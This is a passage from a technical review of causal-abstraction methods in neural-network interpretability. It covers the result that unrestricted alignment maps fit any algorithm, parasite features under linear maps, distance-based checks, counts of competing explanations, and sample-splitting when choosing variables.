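This requirement alone lets $\tau$ mix the whole network together. A constructive abstraction also requires each node to have its own, non-overlapping group of neurons, though some neurons may go unused. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a small hand-built network that decides whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. Two of its neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero if the objects in the first pair are equal, and only one is zero otherwise, so together they represent the variable "is the first pair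 equal?".

The neurons in a trained network seldom divide so neatly into groups. A distributed abstraction therefore first applies an alignment map to each layer, then assigns each node a group of the new coordinates.

An input-restricted abstraction also limits interventions to values that the network computes on some input, possibly after earlier interventions of the same kind. Interchange interventions meet this restriction, so in practice alignment search tests for input-restricted abstraction.

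All of these definitions ask only whether a suitable map exists. Enlarging the family of permitted maps can therefore let more algorithms pass, but it can never exclude one that passed before. Sutter and colleagues compare three families, each of which goes with a view about how networks store information:

| Permitted alignment maps | Where a variable may be stored |
|---|---|
| the identity (no change of coordinates) | in its own group of neurons |
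| orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) | in its own linear subspace |
| any invertible function | in any curved region of the activation space |

### How strong are the theorem's assumptions?

The theorem concerns the third family. It states that any algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the possible inputs are countable, meaning someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, because there are countably many finite strings, and of digital images, because there are finitely many at any resolution. It isn't true of a network that accepts arbitrary real numbers, although a computer can represent only finitely many of those.

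Every layer must also be input-injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activation. A network can violate this, for instance because ReLU turns every negative number into zero. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights is injective with probability one. Their proof covers the activations at all text positions taken together, and they conjecture that injectivity also holds at a single position. For trained transformers they have only indirect evidence, such as earlier work finding that text embeddings retain almost everything about the text.

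Output-surjectivity requires that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that makes that output the clear winner. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and a few may never come first for any activation. This seems to be rare in practice, and it is hardly a concern when a task has only two answers.

The network must also be wide and deep enough for the researcher to assign each inner node of the algorithm its own coordinate, in layers that follow the algorithm's order of steps, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer. A large model easily has room for a small algorithm. However, an algorithm with more successive steps than the network has layers doesn't fit, so causal abstraction can still rule out some algorithms.

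Finally, the network must give the right answer on every input. Few trained networks do, but the proof uses this assumption only to ensure that the network and the algorithm agree when nobody intervenes. If a network makes mistakes, we can redefine the task as whatever the network does, and the theorem then covers every algorithm that makes the same mistakes.

These conditions are mild for a large language model and an algorithm with a few variables, so a researcher could not expect to avoid the theorem's conclusion by finding a condition that fails.

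### How can a map make any algorithm fit?

A small example shows the idea of the proof. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One algorithm for it computes $v = a \text{ AND } b$ and then outputs "$a$ OR $b$, and not $v$". A network could instead hold $\mathbf{h} = (a, b)$ in a layer and output 1 if the two coordinates differ by more than 0.5. This network computes XOR by comparing the inputs and never computes AND.

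Pairing $v$ with the input gives eight codes. Four of them occur naturally, and the other four arise only when someone replaces $v$ with its value from another input. An alignment map has to give each code its own activation:

| Input $(a, b)$ | $v$ | Occurs naturally? | Output the algorithm demands | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | yes | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | yes | 1 | (0, 1) |
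| (1, 0) | 0 | yes | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 1 | yes | 0 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 0) | 1 | no | 0 | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | no | 0 | (3, 3) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | no | 0 | (4, 4) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | no | 1 | (5, 0) |

The network fixes the first four activations, and their outputs are right because the network solves the task. For each of the last four, we can pick any unused activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. If we then run the network on (1, 1) but insert the value of $v$ from (0, 0), the map produces the activation (5, 0) and the network outputs 1, as predicted. Every other interchange intervention also gives the predicted output, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100% for a variable that the network never computes.

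A linear map can't do this. Suppose that inserting the $v$ of (0, 0) into (1, 1) gives an activation $\mathbf{p}$, and inserting the $v$ of (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives $\mathbf{q}$. With a linear map, the two swaps only exchange parts of the same two vectors, so

$$\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{q} = (1, 1) + (0, 0) = (1, 1), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad p_1 - p_2 = -(q_1 - q_2).$$

The output depends only on the size of this difference, so the network gives the same answer in both cases. The algorithm predicts 1 for $\mathbf{p}$ and 0 for $\mathbf{q}$, so at least one prediction is wrong whichever direction the researcher assigns to $v$. Causal abstraction restricted to linear maps correctly rejects this algorithm.

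The eight codes simplify the published proof. There, each coordinate identifies the whole input, so this example would have sixteen codes, four natural and twelve free. For larger networks, the proof proceeds one layer at a time and keeps the values of earlier nodes in the leftover coordinates. It never runs out of activations, because the codes are countable, while each output has uncountably many activations that lead to it. (If one activation makes an output the clear winner, so does every activation close enough to it.)

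The published construction also implies that a network can get a perfect IIA without solving the task. If each coordinate identifies its input, a swap between two different inputs always gives one of the free codes, even when $v$ has the same value in both. The network's own answers matter only in runs without a swap, which the IIA doesn't count.

In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues describe it as extreme overfitting, because building it takes complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm. They also stress that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

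### Can gradient descent find such maps?

They therefore trained alignment maps from all three families and measured IIA on interventions not used in training. Their nonlinear maps were reversible residual networks, which are neural networks whose layers can all be run backwards exactly.

The first task was again the comparison of two pairs. The network had three layers of 16 units and almost never made a mistake. With reversible maps, algorithms that compute the equality of one or both pairs had a nearly perfect IIA in every layer. With orthogonal maps, the same algorithms had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones. A researcher who used only orthogonal maps could reasonably conclude that the equality variables are available early in the network and hard to find later, but the results with reversible maps give no evidence for this.

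More worryingly, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights, which had not learned any algorithm. Guessing gets about half the answers right. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

A further experiment bears most directly on the choice of variables, because the right answer was known. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where each letter stands for the equality of one pair. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" as its inner variables, and another computes "Q" and "P or R". The two always give the same output when nobody intervenes. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the first algorithm's variables in their second layer and others to store the second algorithm's, then tested both algorithms on each:

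| Variables the network was trained to store | Map | IIA, correct algorithm | IIA, rival algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | orthogonal | about 100% | about 75% |
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | reversible | nearly the same for both | nearly the same for both |
| "Q", "P or R" | orthogonal | about 100% | about 65% |
| "Q", "P or R" | reversible | 100% | 100% |

Orthogonal maps picked out the right variables, and reversible maps did not. But training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, where an orthogonal map can easily pick it out. The comparison was therefore biased towards orthogonal maps, and it doesn't show that they would succeed when a network stores its variables in some other way.

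The language model experiments used sentence completions like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. The algorithm for this task has a single variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The models were four sizes of Pythia, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet reversible maps reached perfect IIA on all four when the weights were still random. These maps also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained 31M and 70M models, which fail the task.

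For the largest model, IIA clearly depended on the map's complexity. The model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer reversible map had almost perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only as training proceeded. Linear maps came close only once the model had finished training, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy.

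This last pattern made Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

### Does testing on new data expose a false match?

Testing on new examples exposed the false matches on random networks in one experiment but not in others.

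The inputs in the equality task are random vectors, so the test vectors were almost certainly all new to the map, yet the scores on random networks were still high. A likely explanation is that a random network preserves its input in a scrambled form, and a ten-layer map can learn to unscramble it and compare the vectors itself. The map would then generalise because it had learned the task, even though the network hadn't.

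In the main language experiments, the training and test sets contained different sentences but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely new names, reversible maps no longer worked on the random 410M model. On the trained model, a reversible map still reached perfect IIA and a linear one did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

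That is useful, but it doesn't show which variables the trained network uses. In the experiment with P, Q and R, both algorithms passed the test on fresh data with reversible maps, although the network had been trained to use only one of them. The fresh data came from the same distribution as the training data, and inputs that differed more from the training data might have distinguished the two algorithms.

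### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

For one algorithm, IIA with the trained network stayed at about 50% for all three families of maps, even the reversible ones. This algorithm also solves the task of comparing two pairs, but its only inner variable is a copy of the first object, $x_1$, which it compares with the other objects in its final step. The theorem guarantees a perfect map if its assumptions hold, so either an assumption failed or training didn't find the map.

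Sutter and colleagues checked both possibilities. They found no two inputs with the same activation in samples of 1.28 million, so the network was at least close to injective. When they trained a reversible network as the map on 1,000 examples, it reached an IIA of over 99% on those examples. When they trained it on the full set of 1.28 million, its IIA stayed below about 55% even on the training data. They concluded that the reversible network was too small to represent the complicated function the proof describes.

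This function seems to have been so hard to learn because the network's answer depends only on whether each pair is equal, and training had pushed together the activations of inputs that agree on both equalities. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two activations was about 45 times smaller for inputs that agree on both than for inputs that don't. For the inputs themselves, the ratio was only about two. The activations still encoded the identity of $x_1$, but in differences so small that the map could hardly use them.

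The low score was arguably correct, because a network that has nearly erased $x_1$ doesn't seem to be using a copy of it. But the score depended on the size of the map, which nobody had chosen for this purpose. A larger map might have scored perfectly, as other maps did on random networks. Without a reason to prefer one size, a researcher can't tell whether a low score means that the algorithm is wrong or that the map is too small.

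### Why interventions did not end the dispute over probes

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who permits only linear maps may reject the right variables because the network stores them nonlinearly, but one who permits every map will accept the wrong variables. Between these extremes, a more complex map gives a higher IIA, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity a higher score justifies. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to believe the features are stored linearly.

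Researchers had faced a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a variable from activations. If a simple probe can predict a word's grammatical number, the activations probably represent it fairly directly. If only a large probe can, the probe may be computing it from other information. Researchers tried controlling for how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the variable given the activations. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals solved the problem.

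The XOR example shows that when the alignment map is unrestricted, an intervention can change the output as predicted even if the network doesn't use the information in question. A probe only reads an activation, which can show that information is present but not that the network uses it. An alignment map also determines which activation goes back into the network, so an unrestricted map can put the answer into the network as well as find it there. In this respect, it is less trustworthy than an unrestricted probe.

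Causal abstraction may still be worth requiring. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, but one that other frameworks must complement. However, a condition that nearly every candidate meets doesn't help us choose between them, so causal abstraction is useful even as a necessary condition only if the maps are limited in some way.

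### Is every network really running every algorithm?

Philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. On a naive account, a system implements a computation if some mapping exists from the system's states to the computation's states. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this makes implementation trivial, because with enough freedom in the mapping almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. The definition of distributed abstraction includes conditions like Chalmers's, so Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's.

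They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. A system implements an algorithm if one of these maps re-expresses the system in variables that can be grouped to give the algorithm. Which maps to permit is then a question for the theory of implementation. They are inclined to permit any map, even the contrived ones that the theorem relies on, because control is what matters in an account of causation based on interventions. A map of the kind that the theorem guarantees does give control, since the researcher can set each of the algorithm's variables separately and get exactly the output that the algorithm predicts.

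They place the limit elsewhere, in what makes a good explanation. They illustrate this with a circuit that compares two pairs of objects in an odd way. One unit, $D_1$, records whether the first pair is equal. Another unit, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the circuit outputs $D_2$. No unit records whether the second pair is equal. But the second pair is equal exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, so the invertible map

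$$(D_1, D_2) \mapsto (D_1,\ \text{whether } D_1 = D_2)$$

creates a variable for it. To change the first pair's variable while leaving the new one alone, a researcher has to set $D_1$ and also make $D_2$ depend on the second pair only.

By their definition, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately and then compares the results, but they share the intuition that this algorithm explains the circuit poorly. Besides explaining behaviour already observed, we usually want to know what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. An algorithm helps with that only if the system extends it to new cases. Suppose a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child has a general way of judging sameness, we should expect the child to succeed at comparing arrows too. A variable created by a contrived map gives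 no reason to expect success on new cases.

On this view, the theorem is true but much less damaging, because showing that a network implements an algorithm does not show that the algorithm explains its behaviour. The reply is persuasive about explanation but less so about control, because the control in the XOR example is very limited. We chose the activation (5, 0) because we already knew that the network would output 1. When we set $v$ through that map, we learned nothing about the network that we hadn't used to build the map.

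Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that the required maps were strikingly hard to find, and that even multi-layer reversible networks couldn't learn them. This fits the results for the algorithm that copies $x_1$, but not those for the equality algorithms or the language task, where reversible networks reached high scores even on networks with random weights.

Under their proposal, researchers can still test a set of variables by checking whether it predicts behaviour that was not used to find it. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency. The test with new names works the same way. Neither result shows that only one choice of variables would have predicted well, but either test could have failed, and we can't say the same of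 a test for perfect IIA under an unrestricted map.

The proposal leaves open which maps are likely to give variables that generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard see some reason to prefer linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily use information available in linear form. But they expect some networks to require more complex maps, and the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and task.

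## Is restricting the search to linear maps enough?

Since unrestricted alignment maps let almost any algorithm fit almost any network, researchers usually allow only linear maps, and often only rotations. But linear maps can still give a perfect score to a variable that the network doesn't use, and they may miss variables that it does use.

### How can a linear map join two unrelated directions?

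*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment. Take a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly, and add one neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. No later part of the model uses this neuron, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. A linear map can still combine the neuron with the direction that controls the number of the verb. A researcher who swaps the combined variable from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" will see the verb change from "is" to "are". The model then appears to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural, although it never does.

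A parasite feature combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which changes the output when the activation moves along it. The network itself doesn't connect the two directions.

Addition gives an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is +1 when the ones digits produce a carry and −1 when they don't, but the network doesn't use it to work out the tens digit. The second, $x_2$, is 0 on every ordinary input. If something pushes $x_2$ above 0.5, the network's answer rises by 10, and if something pushes it below −0.5, the answer falls by 10. Now let the alignment map be

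$$u = x_1, \qquad w = x_2 - 0.5\,x_1,$$

and swap $u$ between inputs while keeping $w$. Converting back gives $x_1 = u$ and $x_2 = w + 0.5u$, so the swap reads the first coordinate and writes along $(1, 0.5)$:

| Original input | Input that supplies $u$ | Activation before | Activation after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no carry | carry | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | rises by 10 |
| carry | no carry | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | falls by 10 |
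| no carry | no carry | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | unchanged |
| carry | carry | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | unchanged |

An algorithm with a carry variable predicts exactly these results, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100% even though the network adds numbers in some other way.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that this works under three conditions. Some direction must separate the two groups of inputs, with a gap between them. There must be another direction along which moving far enough one way always gives one answer and moving far enough the other way always gives the other. The gap between the groups must also be large compared with the spread within each group, because the map multiplies every difference by the same factor. That factor must be large enough that a difference between groups changes the answer, but small enough that a difference within a group does not.

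In the example, suppose $x_1$ varies between 0.8 and 1.2 with a carry and between −1.2 and −0.8 without one. Then $x_1$ differs by at least 1.6 between two inputs from different groups, and by at most 0.4 between two from the same group. Any factor between about 0.31 and 1.25 works, so 0.5 still passes every test.

A rotation has less freedom, because it has to read and write along the same direction. In the original example it would still succeed, since a swap along the diagonal moves $x_2$ by 1. But no rotation can move $x_2$ further than that, so all of them would fail if the threshold were 1.5 instead of 0.5. A general linear map could write along $(1, 1)$, move $x_2$ by 2 and succeed. The theorem for rotations therefore has stricter conditions. The groups must be so far apart that the map doesn't need to amplify the difference, and the inputs within each group must also lie close together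 along the steering direction. (The published proof subtracts the steering direction where it should add it, but changing the sign repairs the argument.)

### Do trained networks contain parasite features?

To look for parasite features in real models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates.

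Their first task used the made-up rule from the thought experiment, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They trained maps on 400 sentence pairs for Pythia-1B and tested them on 50 new pairs. The maps strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, and did so more consistently across layers than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, swaps with the maps at the best layer made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other, compared with about 8 times for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the maps and rotations did about equally well, at 12 to 13 times. One explanation they suggest is that rotations also pick up parasite features in that model.

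Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so this result misleads no one by itself. The second task is more worrying because it tests a plausible hypothesis from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B answers more than 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and it may do so by computing a carry. If it does, replacing the carry value in "27 and 64" with the one from "18 and 11", which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one, most clearly at layer 20. A researcher could easily have concluded from this that the model represents the carry.

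Several further results count against that reading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues retrained the map so that a change in the carry would change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and every version reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. No sensible method of addition would subtract 3 from the answer because a carry is missing. The map could evidently connect the carry to almost any change in the answer, so its success with 10 is poor evidence that the network itself connects the carry to a change of 10.

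They also removed the two-dimensional subspace the map had found and ran the model on ordinary additions. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces at the same layer left accuracy at 99.12% on average. With random digits, 45% of additions involve a carry, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should have made far more mistakes. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, so the test is strong evidence but not proof.

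The geometry supports the same conclusion. They moved activations to points across the learned plane and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, the original prompts formed two groups along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. All the prompts lay in a region where the output did not change. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement, a task Pythia-1B does perform. There, singular prompts lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region that produced plural verbs.

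The right angle between the diagonals is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear map can stretch the plane and change its angles. The positions of the prompts are better evidence. If a network uses a variable, inputs that differ in that variable should lie in regions that give different outputs even before anyone intervenes.

A parasite feature joins "causally independent" directions, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues define that phrase only informally, which is a weakness in the account. They offer two signs of independence: the concepts are unrelated, like gender and verb number, or moving along the discriminative direction has no effect on where the steering direction changes the output. The first sign doesn't help with addition, because a carry should be related to the tens digit, so the case there depends on the other experiments.

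We also don't know how often researchers have mistaken parasite features for real variables. The conditions don't seem hard to meet. In a further test on Llama, the map used whether a review was about food or entertainment to control whether the model called it positive or negative, and made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. But of the tasks tested, only the carry is a mechanism that other researchers had proposed as real.

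### What makes such a variable an illusion?

Makelov, Lange and colleagues had described a closely related problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), which the carry example can also illustrate. If nothing later in the network uses $x_1$, then $x_1$ lies in the null space, the set of directions that have no effect on the output. $x_2$ is dormant, because it could change the output but never varies on ordinary inputs. Swapping along a direction between the two uses the differences in $x_1$ to activate $x_2$. They call the result an interpretability illusion, since the intervention works through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

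In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition. Suppose earlier layers write grammatical number along $(1, 1)$, while later layers read only the second coordinate. Half of what the network stores is then in the null space, but $(1, 1)$ still accurately describes how it stores number, so using the null space doesn't make an explanation false. Wu and colleagues also blame the illusions observed in practice on how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

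The first objection doesn't apply to parasite features, because their definition doesn't involve the null space. The discriminative direction may have a causal role elsewhere in the network, and the steering direction may vary on ordinary inputs. The mistake is to claim a connection between them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features.

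The other defence is that a variable found this way still lets a researcher predict and control the output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think the dispute disappears once each side states what it wants from an explanation. The carry example gives a reliable method to someone who only wants to steer the answer up or down by 10, but a wrong answer to someone who wants to know how the network adds. Most papers that report a high IIA claim to explain how the network works.

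### Does distance from ordinary activations reveal the problem?

An obvious precaution is to check whether the intervention has put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues call such states divergent representations and show that they are hard to avoid. Suppose all the activations for one class lie in a disc of radius $r$, with coordinates measured from its centre. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Swapping coordinates between points will eventually produce a point outside any region that isn't a box with its sides along the axes.

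Distributed alignment search (DAS), sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions and adding the average difference between two groups all moved activations measurably away from their natural distribution.

Many of these departures are harmless. If a layer multiplies the activation $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix $W$, and $W\mathbf{v} = 0$, then $W(\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{v}) = W\mathbf{h}$, so adding $\mathbf{v}$ doesn't affect anything downstream of that layer. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in cases that the researcher hasn't tested. Whether a departure is harmless or pernicious depends on the researcher's claim, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

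In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance separates the two kinds by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways do nothing on the benchmark's prompts, but an intervention can activate them by pushing the later layers into an unusual state. By switching the pathways off and repeating an intervention, Liu and Chen could see whether its success had depended on them.

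One of their tasks was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the three designs where the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathways. This version of DAS swapped a single direction, so it was no more flexible than a rotation. When Liu and Chen barred it from the directions that the model really used, it still had successes, again mostly through the planted pathways.

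Distance from natural activations did not identify these false successes. Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by how often it ranked a false success as further from natural activations than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the "he" or "she" task, two common measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Neither scored above 0.62 on any task.

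These experiments show what DAS does when there is a convenient hidden pathway, which Liu and Chen had made strong enough for it to use. To find out how common such pathways are in ordinary models, they developed a test that holds neurons in later layers within the ranges they have on natural inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons going outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful subject-verb interventions depended on this when DAS was applied at the last token and kept from using the main directions.

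The low figures are reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons out of range. On planted pathways where each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the test scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The test could also easily miss a parasite feature. If the feature's steering direction varies naturally on other inputs, the intervention may put the network in a state that is common across inputs but never occurs on the input in question.

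### Would matching variables to neurons give a single answer?

Researchers could restrict the maps further by using no rotation, so that each variable has to match a set of neurons. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning logic gates to its neurons. They found 45,543 interpretations consistent with the circuits' activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Finally, they started instead from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' inner variables. Both algorithms had matches with a perfect IIA, 159 in total.

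Allowing rotations can't reduce these numbers, because leaving the neurons as they are counts as a rotation by zero degrees. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

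The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since the same algorithm in a different set of neurons counts as another explanation. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so an algorithm needs to get only a few cases right to score perfectly. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though adding gates beyond the fourth made little further difference. The much more varied inputs in the earlier experiment may be why rotations could separate the two algorithms for "(P and Q) or (Q and R)".

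The problem seems to extend beyond XOR. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their output. Méloux and colleagues couldn't search the earlier layers and leave open whether the problem persists in language models. They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

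### What might a linear map miss?

The carry example shows that information can lie along a direction without the network using it. The network may also use information stored in some other way.

Some features need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) reports features in pretrained language models that can't be broken down into separate one-dimensional ones. For example, if the days of the week were spaced evenly around a circle, Monday could be at $(1, 0)$ and Wednesday at about $(-0.22, 0.97)$. Replacing only Wednesday's first coordinate with Monday's would give $(1, 0.97)$, which is well outside the circle and closest to Tuesday. Replacing both coordinates would give Monday, as intended.

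Such features are a problem for researchers who treat a single SAE feature or direction as the variable. They don't rule out linear alignment maps, because a rotation can pick out a plane as easily as a line. The researcher only has to choose a large enough subspace.

The "onion" representations that Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 are a more serious challenge. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence after reading it one symbol at a time. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the result, the network stores each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes the symbol and whose order of magnitude encodes its position. The network's state is the sum of these vectors.

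With invented numbers, let the symbols A and B have directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and let the second position have a tenth of the strength of the first:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

All four states lie on one line. Changing the first symbol moves the state a long way along it, and changing the second moves it a short way in the same direction. No linear map can isolate the second symbol, because a linear map always transfers the same fraction of the difference between two states. Copying the second symbol from AB into AA requires transferring the whole difference, but copying it from BB into AA requires transferring only one eleventh. A nonlinear map could identify the first symbol from the state's position along the line, subtract that symbol's contribution, and read the second symbol from what remains.

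The onion networks were small and trained for one purpose. A similar claim about a GPT model trained on moves from the board game Othello turned out to depend on the choice of variables. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2023 that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation by asking whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. The two descriptions carry the same information if we know whose turn it is. But if we code "belongs to the player about to move" and "black is about to move" each as +1 for true and −1 for false, a piece is black when their product is +1, and a product isn't a linear function. So if a model seems to represent a variable nonlinearly, we may have chosen the wrong variable.

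Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that there was no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. They kept the sentence in a revision that cites papers from 2026, so the claim appears to stand. Sutter, Yao and colleagues cite growing evidence that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't fully describe models' representations, but not all of this evidence contradicts the claim. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers along a helix. A helix is curved, but it fits inside a flat subspace of a few dimensions, which a linear map can swap as a whole.

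The lack of a known nonlinear variable is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because researchers who search only with linear maps will seldom find one. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other tasks, and note that all of them assume a linear map will find the causal structure if there is any. Searching with flexible maps doesn't settle the question either, because a high IIA then proves very little.

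A convincing example that linear maps aren't enough would need a variable that no linear map can isolate and a nonlinear map that passes more than the IIA test. The map should fail when trained on an absurd rule, such as subtracting 3 for a missing carry, and removing the variable should harm the behaviour it supposedly controls. The carry in Llama 3.1 8B is an obvious candidate. Rotations can't find it, and the slightly more flexible maps found a parasite feature instead. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that the model may still represent the carry nonlinearly.

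## How can a researcher choose and defend a set of variables?

Each of the usual precautions, such as restricting the search to linear maps, removes a particular source of error, but none is enough on its own to make an inferred variable trustworthy. Together they can support a causal claim about a feature, though often a weaker one than the researcher set out to make.

### Learn the variables on one sample and test them on another

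Social scientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did, since they also have to reduce text to a few variables. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call the rule that does this the codebook function. For example, it might sort candidates' biographies by whether the candidate is a lawyer. Researchers often infer the function from the same documents they want to study. An SAE with labelled features is also a codebook function.

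Reusing the documents leads to overfitting, for the same reason that SAE features chosen for their strong effects look stronger on the prompts used to choose them. Reuse also causes trouble when nobody is hunting for a strong result. Egami and colleagues imagine four people who each write a short answer, with or without some treatment:

| | Topic if treated | Topic if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | candidates' morals | taxes |
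| Person 2 | candidates' morals | taxes |
| Person 3 | polarization | immigration |
| Person 4 | polarization | immigration |

If persons 1 and 2 receive the treatment, the answers mention only morals and immigration, so a sensible codebook has those two categories. If persons 1 and 3 receive it, all four topics appear and the codebook has four. The outcome variable therefore depends on who receives the treatment. The standard theory of experiments assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on another person's treatment, so without further assumptions the researcher can't use it to work out how biased or variable the estimate is.

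Egami and colleagues recommend randomly splitting the documents, by default into halves. The researcher can try any number of codebooks on one half, but must then fix one and apply it to the other half only once. Revising the codebook after seeing those results brings both problems back.

Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, add two safeguards for cases where a language model proposes the categories. A person scores the held-out texts before learning which group each came from, because the model's name for a category may not describe the texts that fall in it. The researchers also archive the proposed categories publicly before they open the held-out data. Interpretability researchers could apply both safeguards to automatically written feature labels. They should also split their prompts by template, because if they split a thousand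 prompts built from five templates at random, all five templates will appear in both halves.

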